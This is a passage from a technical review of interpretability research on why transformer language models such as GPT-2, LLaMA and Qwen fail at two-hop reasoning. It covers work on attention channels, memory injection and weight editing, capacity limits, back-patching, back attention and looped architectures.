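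The method starts with a single prompt in which a head attends strongly from one token to another. It splits the vectors at those two tokens into what each earlier component contributed along each direction the head reads. It then removes the most influential contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most signals used a single direction.

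An automated procedure could describe 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small well enough to reliably tell relevant text from random text, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The signals also depended on the prompt's wording. In GPT-2 Small, they varied with the order of the names. When Franco and colleagues posed the same task in four languages, the model used many of the same components but often passed different signals between them. Information could therefore pass well between two heads on one phrasing of a question and poorly on another, although the study did not test whether this causes wrong answers.

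Franco and colleagues traced one two-hop prompt, "Fact: capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2 2B correctly continued with "Austin". Comparing the signals in such a success with those in a similar failure would be more useful for explaining why models fail at multi-step reasoning.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that reading only a few directions at a time lets a head recognise more kinds of content than it has dimensions, which may explain why heads use so little of the stream. This would not apply to heads that detect identical tokens, for example, because they do not seem to test for a particular kind of content.

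*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes heads as gated channels that transfer information only under two conditions. Two tokens must together activate a matching pair of query and key directions, and the information must lie along a direction that the head's value and output matrices pass on. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) found both in later layers, where the queries of some heads aligned with directions that point to the answer's location and the values of some heads aligned with directions that contain the answer.

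### Supplying the missing bridge

If the second hop fails because the bridge never properly reaches it, supplying the bridge should help. *Memory Injections* (Sakarvadia, Ajith et al., 2023) tried this on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large with prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", where the bridge is the Great Barrier Reef.

They added together the vectors that the model's final output matrix assigns to the bridge's tokens, multiplied the sum by a strength *τ*, and added the result to the output of one attention layer. They tried every layer and strengths from 1 to 15 on 106 handwritten pairs of prompts and 1,000 pairs generated from Wikipedia data. In each pair, one prompt names the bridge and the other only describes it.

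| Prompts and model | Average probability of the answer, bridge named | Average probability of the answer, bridge only described | Average gain from the best injection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten, GPT-2 Small | 15.7% | 8.7% | +45% |
| Handwritten, GPT-2 Large | 28% | 15.7% | +68% |
| Generated, GPT-2 Small | 0.07% | 0.09% | +424% |
| Generated, GPT-2 Large | 0.23% | 0.20% | +204% |

The gains are relative increases, averaged over prompts after excluding outliers. The largest, 424%, would still leave a probability of 0.09% below 0.5%. On the generated prompts, GPT-2 hardly ever favoured the answer even when the prompt named the bridge, so most of these failures probably weren't failures to combine two known facts.

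The handwritten prompts are a better test. Naming the bridge in these prompts nearly doubled the probability of the answer, and the injection recovered a good part of that increase. For example, injecting "Thor" into "The God of Thunder is the son of" raised the probability of "Odin" from 0.84% to 3.37%. Injecting common words instead lowered the answer's average probability across the handwritten prompts by 4% to 10%, so the content of the injection mattered.

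Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, made a lasting change to the weights instead. They first sorted the errors of LLaMA-2-7B on 200 two-hop examples. In the most common type, at 36%, the model stopped at the bridge. For instance, it answered "France" when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship. Such errors would be expected if the bridge never reached the second hop, but several of the other explanations predict them too.

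To find where the second hop went wrong, Li and colleagues ran the model on each failed question and, separately, on the question's second half, which names the bridge entity. They then copied the output of one attention layer or one MLP at a time from the second-half run into the full-question run. Copying the attention output at the last token in layer 18 or 19 raised the probability of the right answer the most.

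Their repair method, CREME, rewrites the output matrix *W* of the attention layer found in this way. Let *k* be the input to this matrix in the failed run, and *v* its output in the run that names the bridge. CREME looks for a new matrix that turns *k* into *v* and otherwise changes as little as possible. The solution is

*W*_new = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*),

where *C* summarises the layer's typical inputs, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying *W*_new by *k* gives exactly *v*, because the second term supplies the difference between *v* and the old output. For an unrelated input, the second term should be small.

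After the edit, LLaMA-2-7B gave the correct answer a higher probability than its earlier wrong answer in 87.5% of cases, up from 59.5%. On paraphrases of the same questions, the figure rose from 35.7% to 52.9%. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a third answer could still be more probable than both. In Li and colleagues' own tests, memory injection reached only 63.0% on the original questions and 40.3% on the paraphrases.

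The edit also helped with other questions that share only the first hop. Li and colleagues corrected the model on the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective invented by the American Edgar Allan Poe. When asked where the creator died, the edited model also answered Baltimore instead of Paris. Inserting only "United States" would not explain this change, so the edit probably supplied some information about Poe. But on average, the probability of the right answer rose by 127% on such questions, compared with 1,700% on the edited ones. Part of that difference reflects a higher starting probability (13% rather than 3%), but the edit may also have inserted much of the answer to the edited question.

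### What a successful injection shows

These repairs show that GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 can often use the bridge when researchers supply it. Because the repairs bypass the connection between heads, they don't establish that a weak connection caused the original failure.

An injection could succeed because the model had never worked out the bridge. It could also succeed because the researchers supplied the bridge in an earlier layer, in a more usable form, or strongly enough to outweigh a competing answer. And in many failed cases, information about the bridge reaches the last position without an injection.

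The injected vector may also make the answer more likely without a second lookup. Thor and Odin appear together so often that adding "Thor" could favour "Odin" whatever the question was. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared injecting the bridge with injecting common words, which doesn't rule out this explanation. A stricter control would be to inject "Thor" into prompts about a different relation, such as his mother or weapon, and check that the answer changes to match.

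To test the connection itself, researchers would have to keep the model's own representation of the bridge and amplify only the part that a particular later head reads. As a natural control, they could amplify an equally large part that the head ignores. Neither repair study ran this test. Merullo and colleagues' intervention on the inhibition channel comes closest, but it covered only lists.

### Hard limits on capacity

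Separate research examines whether attention can carry enough information for multi-step reasoning. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on the ability of a single attention layer to compose two functions. The prompt lists the values of a function *g*, such as each person's mother, and a function *f*, such as each person's profession. The model must then find *f*(*g*(*x*)), such as the profession of John's mother.

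Suppose each function covers *n* items, and the layer has *H* heads that each output *d* numbers with *p* bits of precision. If *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is less than *n* log₂ *n*, the layer cannot answer every such question correctly.

In the proof, three people each hold part of the prompt. Faye has the list for *f*, Grace the list for *g*, and Xavier the question. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier one message, but they can't talk to each other. Faye knows *x*, but not *g*(*x*), so she can't tell which entry of her list Xavier will need. There are *nⁿ* possible lists, so she needs *n* log₂ *n* bits to describe hers completely. If she sends fewer, two different lists must produce the same message, and Xavier will get some questions wrong.

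With a single attention layer, Faye has very little to send. Each head's output is a weighted average, so her tokens affect it only through what they add to the numerator (*d* numbers) and the denominator (one number). At *p* bits per number, this comes to *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits over all *H* heads. If the layer could always answer correctly, Xavier could too, which contradicts the first part of the argument.

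A layer with 12 heads of dimension 64, as in GPT-2 Small, has a limit of 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits at 16-bit precision. *n* log₂ *n* first exceeds this at *n* = 1,218. In the theorem, *d* is called the embedding dimension, but in the paper's definitions and proof it is the length of one head's output. If *d* were the width of the full stream, 768, the threshold would be about 11,000.

Even above the threshold, the guaranteed failure rate is low. The failure rate is at least *R*/(3*n* log₂ *n*), where *R* is the shortfall in bits. This lower bound is about 14% for *n* = 2,000 and never exceeds one third.

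The theorem is weaker evidence about two-hop questions than its subject suggests. Peng and colleagues point out that the proof barely uses *g*. The proof also rules out looking up a single fact in a long list when the answer has to appear at the last token. In a one-layer model, the last token's query comes from that token alone, so it can't use information about the question to direct where the heads read. A second layer removes this obstacle, because the first can bring the missing information to the last token. Peng and colleagues say that these bounds "break down for multiple layers". The theorem also applies only to facts listed in the prompt. A fact stored in the weights, such as who married John Lennon, doesn't have to pass through attention in the same way.

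*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism that avoids some of these limits. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument to deeper networks, counting each attention layer as one round of communication. The hard task for a network with *L* layers is to compose *L* functions. The result shows that extra layers don't remove the limit altogether. But for a 32-layer model, the theorem concerns a chain of 32 functions over very long lists, so it doesn't cover a two-hop question.

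Assuming an unproven but widely accepted conjecture about computer memory, Peng and colleagues also show that transformers with any fixed number of layers cannot reliably solve large enough instances of certain problems. One such problem is finding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a start to a goal. By their account, the difficulty begins when the number of steps exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is around 10 steps, ignoring constant factors.

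Short questions rarely require more information than a head can carry. Picking one name out of a million takes about 20 bits, and a single head that passes on 64 numbers of 16 bits each has a nominal capacity of 1,024 bits. The inhibition channel in *Talking Heads* began to fail at around ten objects, although telling ten objects apart takes little more than three bits. If poor transfer does cause two-hop failures, it is probably because training produced narrow or badly aligned channels, since the architecture allows much wider ones.

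## Intermediate answers that arrive too late

Information about the bridge is useless if the layers that hold the second fact have already run, even if it passes cleanly from one head to the next. The bridge could come too late in two ways.

The network may run out of layers before it finishes the second lookup, in which case a deeper network should do better. Or many layers may remain, but none of them may contain the fact it needs. Extra layers would then help only if training also stored the fact in them.

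### Comparing failed and successful runs

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) after studying six models from the LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. Their main example is the question about "Imagine".

They first removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the description. For the running example, they tried "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question for any model that answered Yoko Ono to either. This left at least 70,000 questions per model. They then sampled 172 to 656 successes per model from these questions, and 202 to 595 failures in which the model answered both single questions correctly but not the combined one.

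They then used Patchscopes to look for the bridge at the song title. Depending on the model, they could read it there in 41% to 78% of failures and 46% to 75% of successes. In Llama 3 8B, it was 46% for both, so finding the bridge was evidently not enough to answer correctly.

Biran and colleagues regard such figures as lower bounds because decoding can miss information. But decoding can also produce false positives. The team inserted the vector from every layer into every layer of the decoding prompt and generated three continuations each time, or about 3,000 attempts per question in a 32-layer model. They counted the bridge as decoded if even one attempt mentioned it. The decoding run also passes the vector through the network again, which could complete a lookup that the original run never finished.

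If lateness causes the failures, the bridge should appear later in failed runs than in successful ones. It did in four of the six models. The largest difference relative to the model's depth was in Llama 3 8B, where the bridge first became readable around layer 9 in successes and layer 12 in failures. In LLaMA-2-13B and Pythia-6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failures. The models also had many layers left after the bridge appeared. In Llama 3 70B's failures, it was readable by about layer 29 of 80 on average. If timing is the problem there, the remaining 50 or so layers must lack the second fact or be unable to use it.

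### Information passing to the last word

Biran and colleagues also tested whether information travels from the song title to the last word, where the model must answer. They blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and separately looked for the bridge at the last word. At least one method detected a transfer in 71% to 95% of failures.

This range is less informative than it looks because the test was looser for failed runs. In successful runs, blocking attention counted as a detection only if it made the model lose the right answer. Failed runs had no right answer to lose, so any change in the generated text counted. A model that only used the song's title to make a bad guess would pass this test. Patchscopes found the bridge itself at the last word in only 25% to 67% of failures.

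In Llama 3 8B, the transfer began around layer 10 in successful runs and layer 7 in failed ones. In the failed runs, the model may have passed information on before identifying Lennon, which fits the timing explanation. However, the looser rule for failures also makes early detection more likely.

Another result suggests a cause other than timing. In 33% to 65% of failures, Patchscopes could decode the correct final answer at the last word. If those readings are right, the second lookup had worked, and something else kept the model from outputting "Yoko Ono".

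### Back-patching

To test the timing explanation more directly, Biran and colleagues gave the bridge a second chance to pass through the earlier layers:

1. Run the failed question as usual and record the vector at one position after a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, but replace the vector at that position after an earlier layer, such as layer 8, with the recorded one.
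3. Let the network continue from there and generate an answer.

Layers 9 to 20 now process a vector that has already been through them once, so if layer 10 holds the fact about Lennon's spouse, the network can use it. Unlike the memory injections described earlier, back-patching doesn't require the researcher to know the bridge.

Biran and colleagues did this separately at the song title and at the last word, and tried different pairs of layers. They counted a failure as repaired if any pair produced the right answer.

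| Model | Layers | Possible layer pairs | Failures repaired at the title | Failures repaired at the last word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 630 | 63% | 62% |

Patches at the last word in LLaMA-2-13B worked best when they moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the timing explanation predicts. Patches at the title worked best when the vector came from the lower layers, where the model was still identifying the bridge entity, so some of the successful patches there probably helped the model find Lennon rather than look up his spouse.

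### Why the repair rate is an upper bound

A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a single success among them is enough. If each patch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by luck, and the patches were independent, at least one would produce it in about 39% of failures (1 − 0.999^496).

Neighbouring layers contain similar vectors, so the patches are not independent, and chance should produce fewer repairs than it would with independent patches. The repair rate also doesn't simply rise with the number of pairs. Pythia-6.9B reached 66% with 496 pairs at the title, while LLaMA-2-13B reached only 32% with 780. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain all the repairs, but measuring its share requires control patches.

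A single pair chosen in advance can't repair more failures than the whole search, and would probably repair far fewer. Biran and colleagues present the figures as a measure of the method's potential and say it isn't yet a practical way to answer questions. They also report that back-patching kept 100% of the successes correct, but this means only that at least one pair left each answer intact. Other pairs may have damaged it.

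Liu and colleagues suggest that a genuine repair could also occur because back-patching strengthens an early, direct recall of the final answer, without a second lookup. In 37% of the two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and where both entities were readable, the answer appeared at the last word earlier than the bridge appeared at the subject. For four-hop questions, the figure was 70%.

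Liu and colleagues' own causal test gives this alternative less support in Llama 3 8B. When they disturbed the early-layer vectors at the end of the prompt, the probability of the right answer fell much less than when they disturbed those at the subject. The early signs of the answer therefore seem to contribute fairly little to this model's output. The effect at the end of the prompt was stronger in GPT-J, an older and weaker model.

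### Letting lower layers read higher ones

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied a word order that makes the intermediate answer more likely to arrive late. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", "Mozart" comes before both relations, so the network can't start looking up his mother until it reaches "mother". But in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the song title comes after both relations.

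Yu and colleagues traced the answer through individual neurons, by which they mean single MLP units and single dimensions of a head's output. For a neuron that adds the vector *v* to the residual stream *h*, its importance for the answer *s* is

log *p*(*s* | *h* + *v*) − log *p*(*s* | *h*),

where *p* is the probability that the logit lens gives. Neurons in early layers rarely favour the answer directly. For these, the researchers measured how strongly each MLP unit activates the 300 most important attention neurons.

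In LLaMA-2-7B, layers 7 to 20 mainly supplied general information about a person, and layers 20 to 31 combined this with the relation to produce an answer. On 568 selected questions in which all three entities were people, the model answered 52.3% correctly. It gave the intermediate answer in 42.4% and skipped the first relation in the other 5.3%. For a question about the spouse of Mozart's mother, the first error would give his mother, Maria, and the second would give his own wife, Constanze.

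When the model answered with the bridge entity, Maria, instead of her husband, Leopold, the high layers at the word "mother" had a stronger influence on the output. In these runs, the last word took up information about Maria at around layer 28. The remaining layers could still use it to raise Leopold's score, but they raised Maria's more. Yu and colleagues conclude that the timing explanation is partly right. The late layers contain some of the second fact, but its effect is too weak to make Leopold's score higher than Maria's.

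Their remedy, back attention, lets a low layer read from higher ones. In ordinary attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same layer. In back attention, the network first completes a normal pass and then computes

*B* = softmax(*h*_low *W*_Q (*h*_high *W*_K)ᵀ / √*d*) (*h*_high *W*_V) *W*_O,

where *h*_low contains the vectors entering the low layer, *h*_high contains the vectors from the higher layers, and *d* is the length of each query. The network adds *B* to the low layer's input and runs again from there. This resembles back-patching, except that training determines which layers and positions to copy from, and information can move from one word to another.

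The first test of back attention used small transformers trained to add two or three numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy without back attention and 93.8% with it. A two-layer model reached 92.5%, but the one-layer model with back attention had only 57% as many parameters.

They then added the back attention mechanism to layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained only the new weights. On two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. In the Mozart example, the last word at layer 6 attended mainly to layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where a bridge answer that formed late would be.

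The gain is measured against the original models, which were not trained on these datasets, so some of it may come from practice with the questions. Comparing back attention at different layers of the first LLaMA 7B model avoids much of this problem, because each version trained on the same sums. Accuracy was highest with back attention at layer 6 (93.2%, up from 67.1% in the original model) and fell steadily with back attention at higher layers. This suggests that returning information early helps because many layers can then use it, although back attention at higher layers also had fewer layers to read from.

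### Storing each fact twice

A network that can't return to an earlier layer can keep a second copy of each fact in a later one. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) looked for evidence of such copies by measuring how much information models have to store.

Earlier research had found that well-trained transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. Consider 1,000 people with 17 relations each, such as mother or boss. Naming one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the cost depends on how the model answers two-hop questions:

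| Method | Information to store | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---:|---:|
| One copy of each fact, used for both hops | 170,000 bits | 85,000 |
| Two copies of each fact, one for each hop | 340,000 bits | 170,000 |
| A separate answer for every two-hop question | 2.9 million bits | 1.4 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people. When the models answered two-hop questions directly, the amount they learned fitted two stored copies of each fact better than either alternative. When they wrote out the first answer, it fitted one copy, as we would expect if the models can process a written answer starting from the first layer again.

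The capacity estimate is rough. On single facts, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, and the results were less consistent for 12-layer models than for 4-layer models. Probes also gave no support, because they recovered the bridge no better from models that seemed to combine facts than from models that seemed to memorise answers.

The models' behaviour on new questions provides stronger evidence. Every fact appeared in training as a direct question, but Johnston and colleagues kept some facts out of the two-hop questions. A model that had learned from a direct question who Mary's boss is could not use that fact as a second hop unless it had already practised doing so, and the same was true for first hops. When the models had seen every fact at the right hop and only the full combination was new, they could often answer. If the models stored one shared copy of each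 fact, it shouldn't matter where in a question the fact had appeared.

A second copy doesn't always form. In another experiment, each person had only four relations, and the training set contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. Some small models memorised the two-hop answers separately and could not answer any of the held-out questions.

This may help explain why, in an earlier study by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B sometimes combined an invented first fact with a real second one but failed when both were invented. During pretraining, a model has more chances to store a late copy of a real fact that appears in many contexts than it has to store one of an invented fact that appears only in a small training set. But the second copy could also differ in form rather than depth, and the capacity measurements don't distinguish between these possibilities.

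*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives more direct evidence on depth, using probes and activation patching on models trained to answer questions that chain up to four facts. To test each step, the patching compared questions that differed in only one entity in the chain. The models looked up the facts layer by layer, so longer chains needed more layers.

### Failures that more depth does not cure

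In pretrained models, the best evidence that the bridge entity must be available by a certain layer comes from inserting the correct one at different layers. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) took the model's vector for the bridge entity from a neutral sentence, "This is about" followed by the entity's name. The test prompt asked for the second fact but described the bridge entity without naming it. Shi replaced the vector at the end of that description with the one from the neutral sentence.

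Without the replacement, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B answered 3% to 6% of the questions correctly. Replacing the vector in the early to middle layers raised this to 20% to 26%, not far below the 22% to 34% they achieved when the prompt named the bridge. Replacing it in late layers failed. Because the researcher supplied the bridge in a usable form, the late failures are hard to explain unless the bridge arrived too late for the model to use it.

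But Shi also found failures that extra layers barely reduced. After fine-tuning on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B could state the fact but correctly answered only 30% of the two-hop questions that used it as the first hop. The 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B answered only 38%. In the smaller model, the vector at the bridge still resembled the old country more often than the new one. On a fill-in version of the questions, replacing that vector with the model's usual one for the new country raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55% without adding any layers.

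*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a small eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch, that also had layers left after finding the intermediate answer. It had that answer by layer 5, but still failed whenever the second fact had appeared in training only as a single-step question. For single-step questions, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only turned it into an output. Retraining layer 5 and above on the missing facts, with internal vectors as input, substantially improved the results.

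This rules out a simple shortage of layers, but the timing explanation could still be right. The retraining may have worked because it stored a second copy of each fact in layers above the point where the intermediate answer appears.

A looped architecture, which runs the same layers twice, should make every fact available for both hops. Yet in *DiscoLoop* (2026), such a model was still far from perfect on fact combinations absent from its training. Adjusting the vectors at the bridge, without further training, nearly closed the gap. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a related failure in a GPT-2 model, whose representation of the bridge entity as an output did not match its representation of the same entity as an input. Extra training on the bridge entities restored two-hop reasoning without adding depth.

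Timing alone also can't explain why models in Balesni and colleagues' experiments failed almost completely on pairs of invented facts, since roughly half the pairs should still have been in a workable order. Training the facts into layers in the right order didn't solve the problem either.

Finally, the depth at which facts are stored can't explain every failure, because some involve no stored facts. Detkov and colleagues' models, for example, often failed to name a node two steps away in a network whose links were all in the prompt.

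## Later layers that cannot use the intermediate answer

A network may identify Lennon with many layers remaining and still fail to look up his wife, because its later layers never learned to start a lookup from an internal vector. In training, the fact about Lennon's marriage mostly appears in sentences that contain his name. The name enters at the first layer, so the lower layers do the lookup. The two-hop question never mentions him, so the network has only a vector that forms partway up, and only the layers above that point can use it.

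Balesni and colleagues suggest this is why their models failed on invented facts. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training shapes a vector that raises the score of the output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, training shapes a lookup that starts from "Hay" as an input word. Learning both facts separately doesn't make that vector a suitable starting point for the lookup. They offer this only as a hypothesis, but others have tested versions of it in small transformers trained from scratch.

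Later layers may be unable to use the bridge for two reasons, and a model can have either problem or both. The bridge's vector may have the wrong form for a lookup, or the later layers may not contain the second fact at all. The second problem is also one way the bridge can arrive too late.

### Learning to combine artificial facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) provided the artificial setting that most of this research uses. Its facts randomly connect made-up entities through made-up relations, so the model can't rely on outside knowledge. The model trains on all the individual facts and on two-hop questions built from most of them. At first it only memorises the training questions. Much later it starts to answer new two-hop questions, a delayed improvement called grokking.

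*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that models improved on two-hop questions only when training included more than about 5.4 two-hop questions per single fact. 2WikiMultiHopQA, a common set of questions about real entities, has about 0.5 per fact. No matter how long the models trained, they failed on two-hop questions whose facts had appeared in training only as single-fact questions.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that this failure comes almost entirely from the second hop. Their eight-layer model first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new combinations of facts that had appeared in training both alone and inside two-hop questions. Finally, it learned to answer questions whose first hop was a fact that had appeared only alone, but it never learned to use such a fact as the second hop.

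The model also had to practise each fact in the position where new questions would use it. When Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop of all two-hop training questions, the model failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, even though it had practised them as first hops. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop during training, the earlier the model could use it that way in new questions.

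The first hop is easier because of the order of the tokens. In this artificial language, the running example would read "Imagine, performer, spouse". A transformer can't use later tokens, so at "performer" it computes the same vector as it would for the single-fact question "Imagine, performer". Training on that fact therefore also trains the first hop. Training on the spouse fact doesn't help the second hop in this way, because its question begins with "Lennon", which doesn't appear in the two-hop question. In English, "The spouse of" comes before "the performer of Imagine", so training on single facts may help less even with the first hop.

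Ye and colleagues used a stricter form of activation patching to find the bridge inside the model. In the running example, they would copy the vector at "performer" from the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" into a question about the birthplace of the director of "Jaws". If the vector stands for Lennon in a form the model can use, the answer should change from Cincinnati to Liverpool. Such patches hardly ever worked in the first stage of training. Later they worked mainly in the middle layers, at the first relation.

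Researchers can read the bridge from a vector long before the model can use it. During the memorisation stage, the logit lens recovered the bridge from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases with practised facts, although the model could not yet answer new two-hop questions. In the second stage, the researchers inserted the vectors of unpractised first facts into other questions and let the model process them further. They could then read the bridge in 98.6% of cases, but the model still got the two-hop questions built on those facts wrong. This is consistent with Biran and colleagues' finding that they could read the bridge in Llama 3 8B as often when the model failed as when it succeeded.

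Success correlated with how similar the vectors for one entity became across different questions. Vectors from practised facts converged as the model learned to combine those facts, and vectors from unpractised facts joined them in the third stage. But similarity was not enough for a correct answer. In larger models and on three-hop questions, the vectors converged well before accuracy rose. The third stage appeared when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were.

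### An eight-layer model that finds the bridge and fails

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* took the analysis furthest. Its network has 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, 40,000 in total. The 273,600 two-hop training questions used 38,000 of these facts (the "practised" facts) and left out the other 2,000. After 3.5 million training steps, the eight-layer model answered new combinations of two practised facts perfectly. It scored over 80% when only the first fact was unpractised, but almost zero when the second was unpractised, whether or not the first was practised.

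The logit lens showed the bridge forming at the first relation by layer 5 and the answer rising at the second relation from layer 6. To check that the layer 5 vector represents the bridge, the researchers replaced it with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. For "Imagine", this would be like using the vector the model forms for Lennon from a description of him as Julian's father. They also replaced the second relation so that the model could not rely on an answer it had already prepared. During training, replacements from practised facts began to work when the model learned to combine practised facts. Replacements from unpractised facts began to work later, when the model learned to answer questions with an unpractised first fact. Accuracy fell when the vector was replaced with random noise, so the model was using the information in the original vector.

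The first hop therefore works, and the failure occurs later. To find out what the upper layers do, the researchers fitted a linear map from the vector at the last relation in a middle layer to the final vector at the same position. For single questions, the map from layer 5 was almost exact, because the upper layers only convert an existing answer into an output, but the fit was much worse for two-hop questions.

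The poor fit is weaker evidence about the upper layers' abilities than it might seem. At layer 5 the bridge entity is still at the first relation's position, and the linear map takes only the vector at the second relation's position as input, so it could not predict the answer however capable the upper layers were. The test does establish that single questions put little pressure on the upper layers to learn lookups.

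An attention knockout experiment supports this more directly. In single questions, blocking attention from the relation to the entity in the lower layers reduced accuracy, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 made little difference. In two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The second hop takes place in layers that never had to perform a lookup for single questions.

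To retrain these layers on the missing lookups, the researchers collected the layer 5 vectors for each entity and relation from practised two-hop questions. They paired these vectors to represent the 2,000 unpractised facts, fed each pair into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answer. They alternated this with ordinary training so that the model would keep its other abilities. After only 7,750 steps, the model improved on both kinds of question that it had failed. Training included no two-hop questions about these facts, although the exercise closely resembles the second half of one.

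A variation helps to show whether the upper layers fail because they lack a fact or because the intermediate answer reaches them as a vector in the wrong form. The researchers fed the ordinary input vectors for each single fact directly into layer 5, giving the upper half of the network its own copy of every fact, and trained those four layers to answer.

| Two-hop question | Ordinary training | Upper half also trained on single facts | Each half trained separately on single facts | Looped model |
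|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Practised first fact, unpractised second | Almost 0% | Nearly 100% | High | 97% |
| Unpractised first fact, practised second | Over 80% | About 6% | 25% | 97% |
| Both facts unpractised | Almost 0% | About 4% | 15% | 84% |

A copy of the second fact in the upper layers raised accuracy from almost zero to nearly 100% for practised first facts, but it didn't help for unpractised ones, most likely because their vectors were no longer in a form the upper layers could use. The researchers blame the drop from over 80% to 6% on interference between two ways of learning the same facts, and training the two halves separately reduced it. In this model, the second hop therefore needs both a copy of the fact in the upper layers and a bridge vector in the form those layers have learned to use.

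### Whether the MLPs are at fault

The retraining experiments changed whole layers, including the attention heads, so they locate the fault in the upper layers but don't show which component is responsible. The MLPs could be at fault, since they store much of a model's factual knowledge. But the heads in these layers have to fetch the bridge from another position, and retraining might have taught them to fetch it better.

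Evidence from pretrained models is indirect, and some of it points to attention. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each component of GPT-2 Large contributed to the answers to 100 two-hop questions. MLPs contributed most in layers 0 to 10, and another group of MLPs stood out around layers 17 to 22, which may be where the model combines the facts. In layers 29 to 35, both heads and MLPs contributed strongly. These estimates don't show which component fails, because a component can contribute strongly without being the one that fails. In the same study's editing experiment, training only the MLPs worked much less well than training the heads and MLPs of the mapped circuit together.

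Liu and colleagues examined questions that models got wrong despite knowing every fact needed. The final answer was barely readable in the early layers, especially at the last token. In the later attention layers, its probability often stayed low or rose no higher than that of a bridge entity. They attribute the errors to weak recall in the early layers and weak extraction by the later attention layers. In Li and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-2-7B, copying in an attention layer's output also helped most. This would be expected if the MLPs above that layer could do the second lookup once attention brought them the right input.

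A direct test would repeat the retraining twice, once updating only the upper MLPs and once updating only the upper attention heads. None of these studies included that comparison.

### Using the same layers for both hops

If the lower layers can perform a lookup that the upper layers can't, the network could use the same layers twice. In the looped version of the eight-layer model, layers 5 to 8 share their weights with layers 1 to 4. Trained on the same data, it correctly answered 97% of questions where only the second fact was unpractised and 84% where both facts were. An appendix to the paper puts the latter figure at 60%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the ordinary model scored almost zero.

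Looping also improved results on Wikidata facts about real people, where the two scores were 79% and 66%. These facts came from an unusually dense part of Wikidata, chosen so that training would contain enough two-hop questions. Training a model to write out the intermediate answer works better still. Earlier research on the artificial data reached nearly 100% when both facts were unpractised.

Sharing weights brought the bridge's internal vector closer to that of an ordinary input word. In the looped model, the bridge's vector after layer 5 of a two-hop question had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the vector for its name after layer 1 of a single-hop question. In the ordinary model, the similarity was −0.003. Looping both supplies the missing facts and encourages a common form, so we can't tell from its success which of these mattered more.

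*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) favours the explanation that later layers lack the facts they need. Its four-layer model failed on unpractised facts when its layers ran once, but learned to combine them when the layers ran two or more times. An ordinary eight-layer model with the same amount of computation never learned to, although the logit lens could recover the intermediate answer. The paper argues that training did not push the model to store unpractised facts in its deeper layers. Learning was slow even with looping. A model that ran its layers twice needed about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran them four times needed about 2,000.

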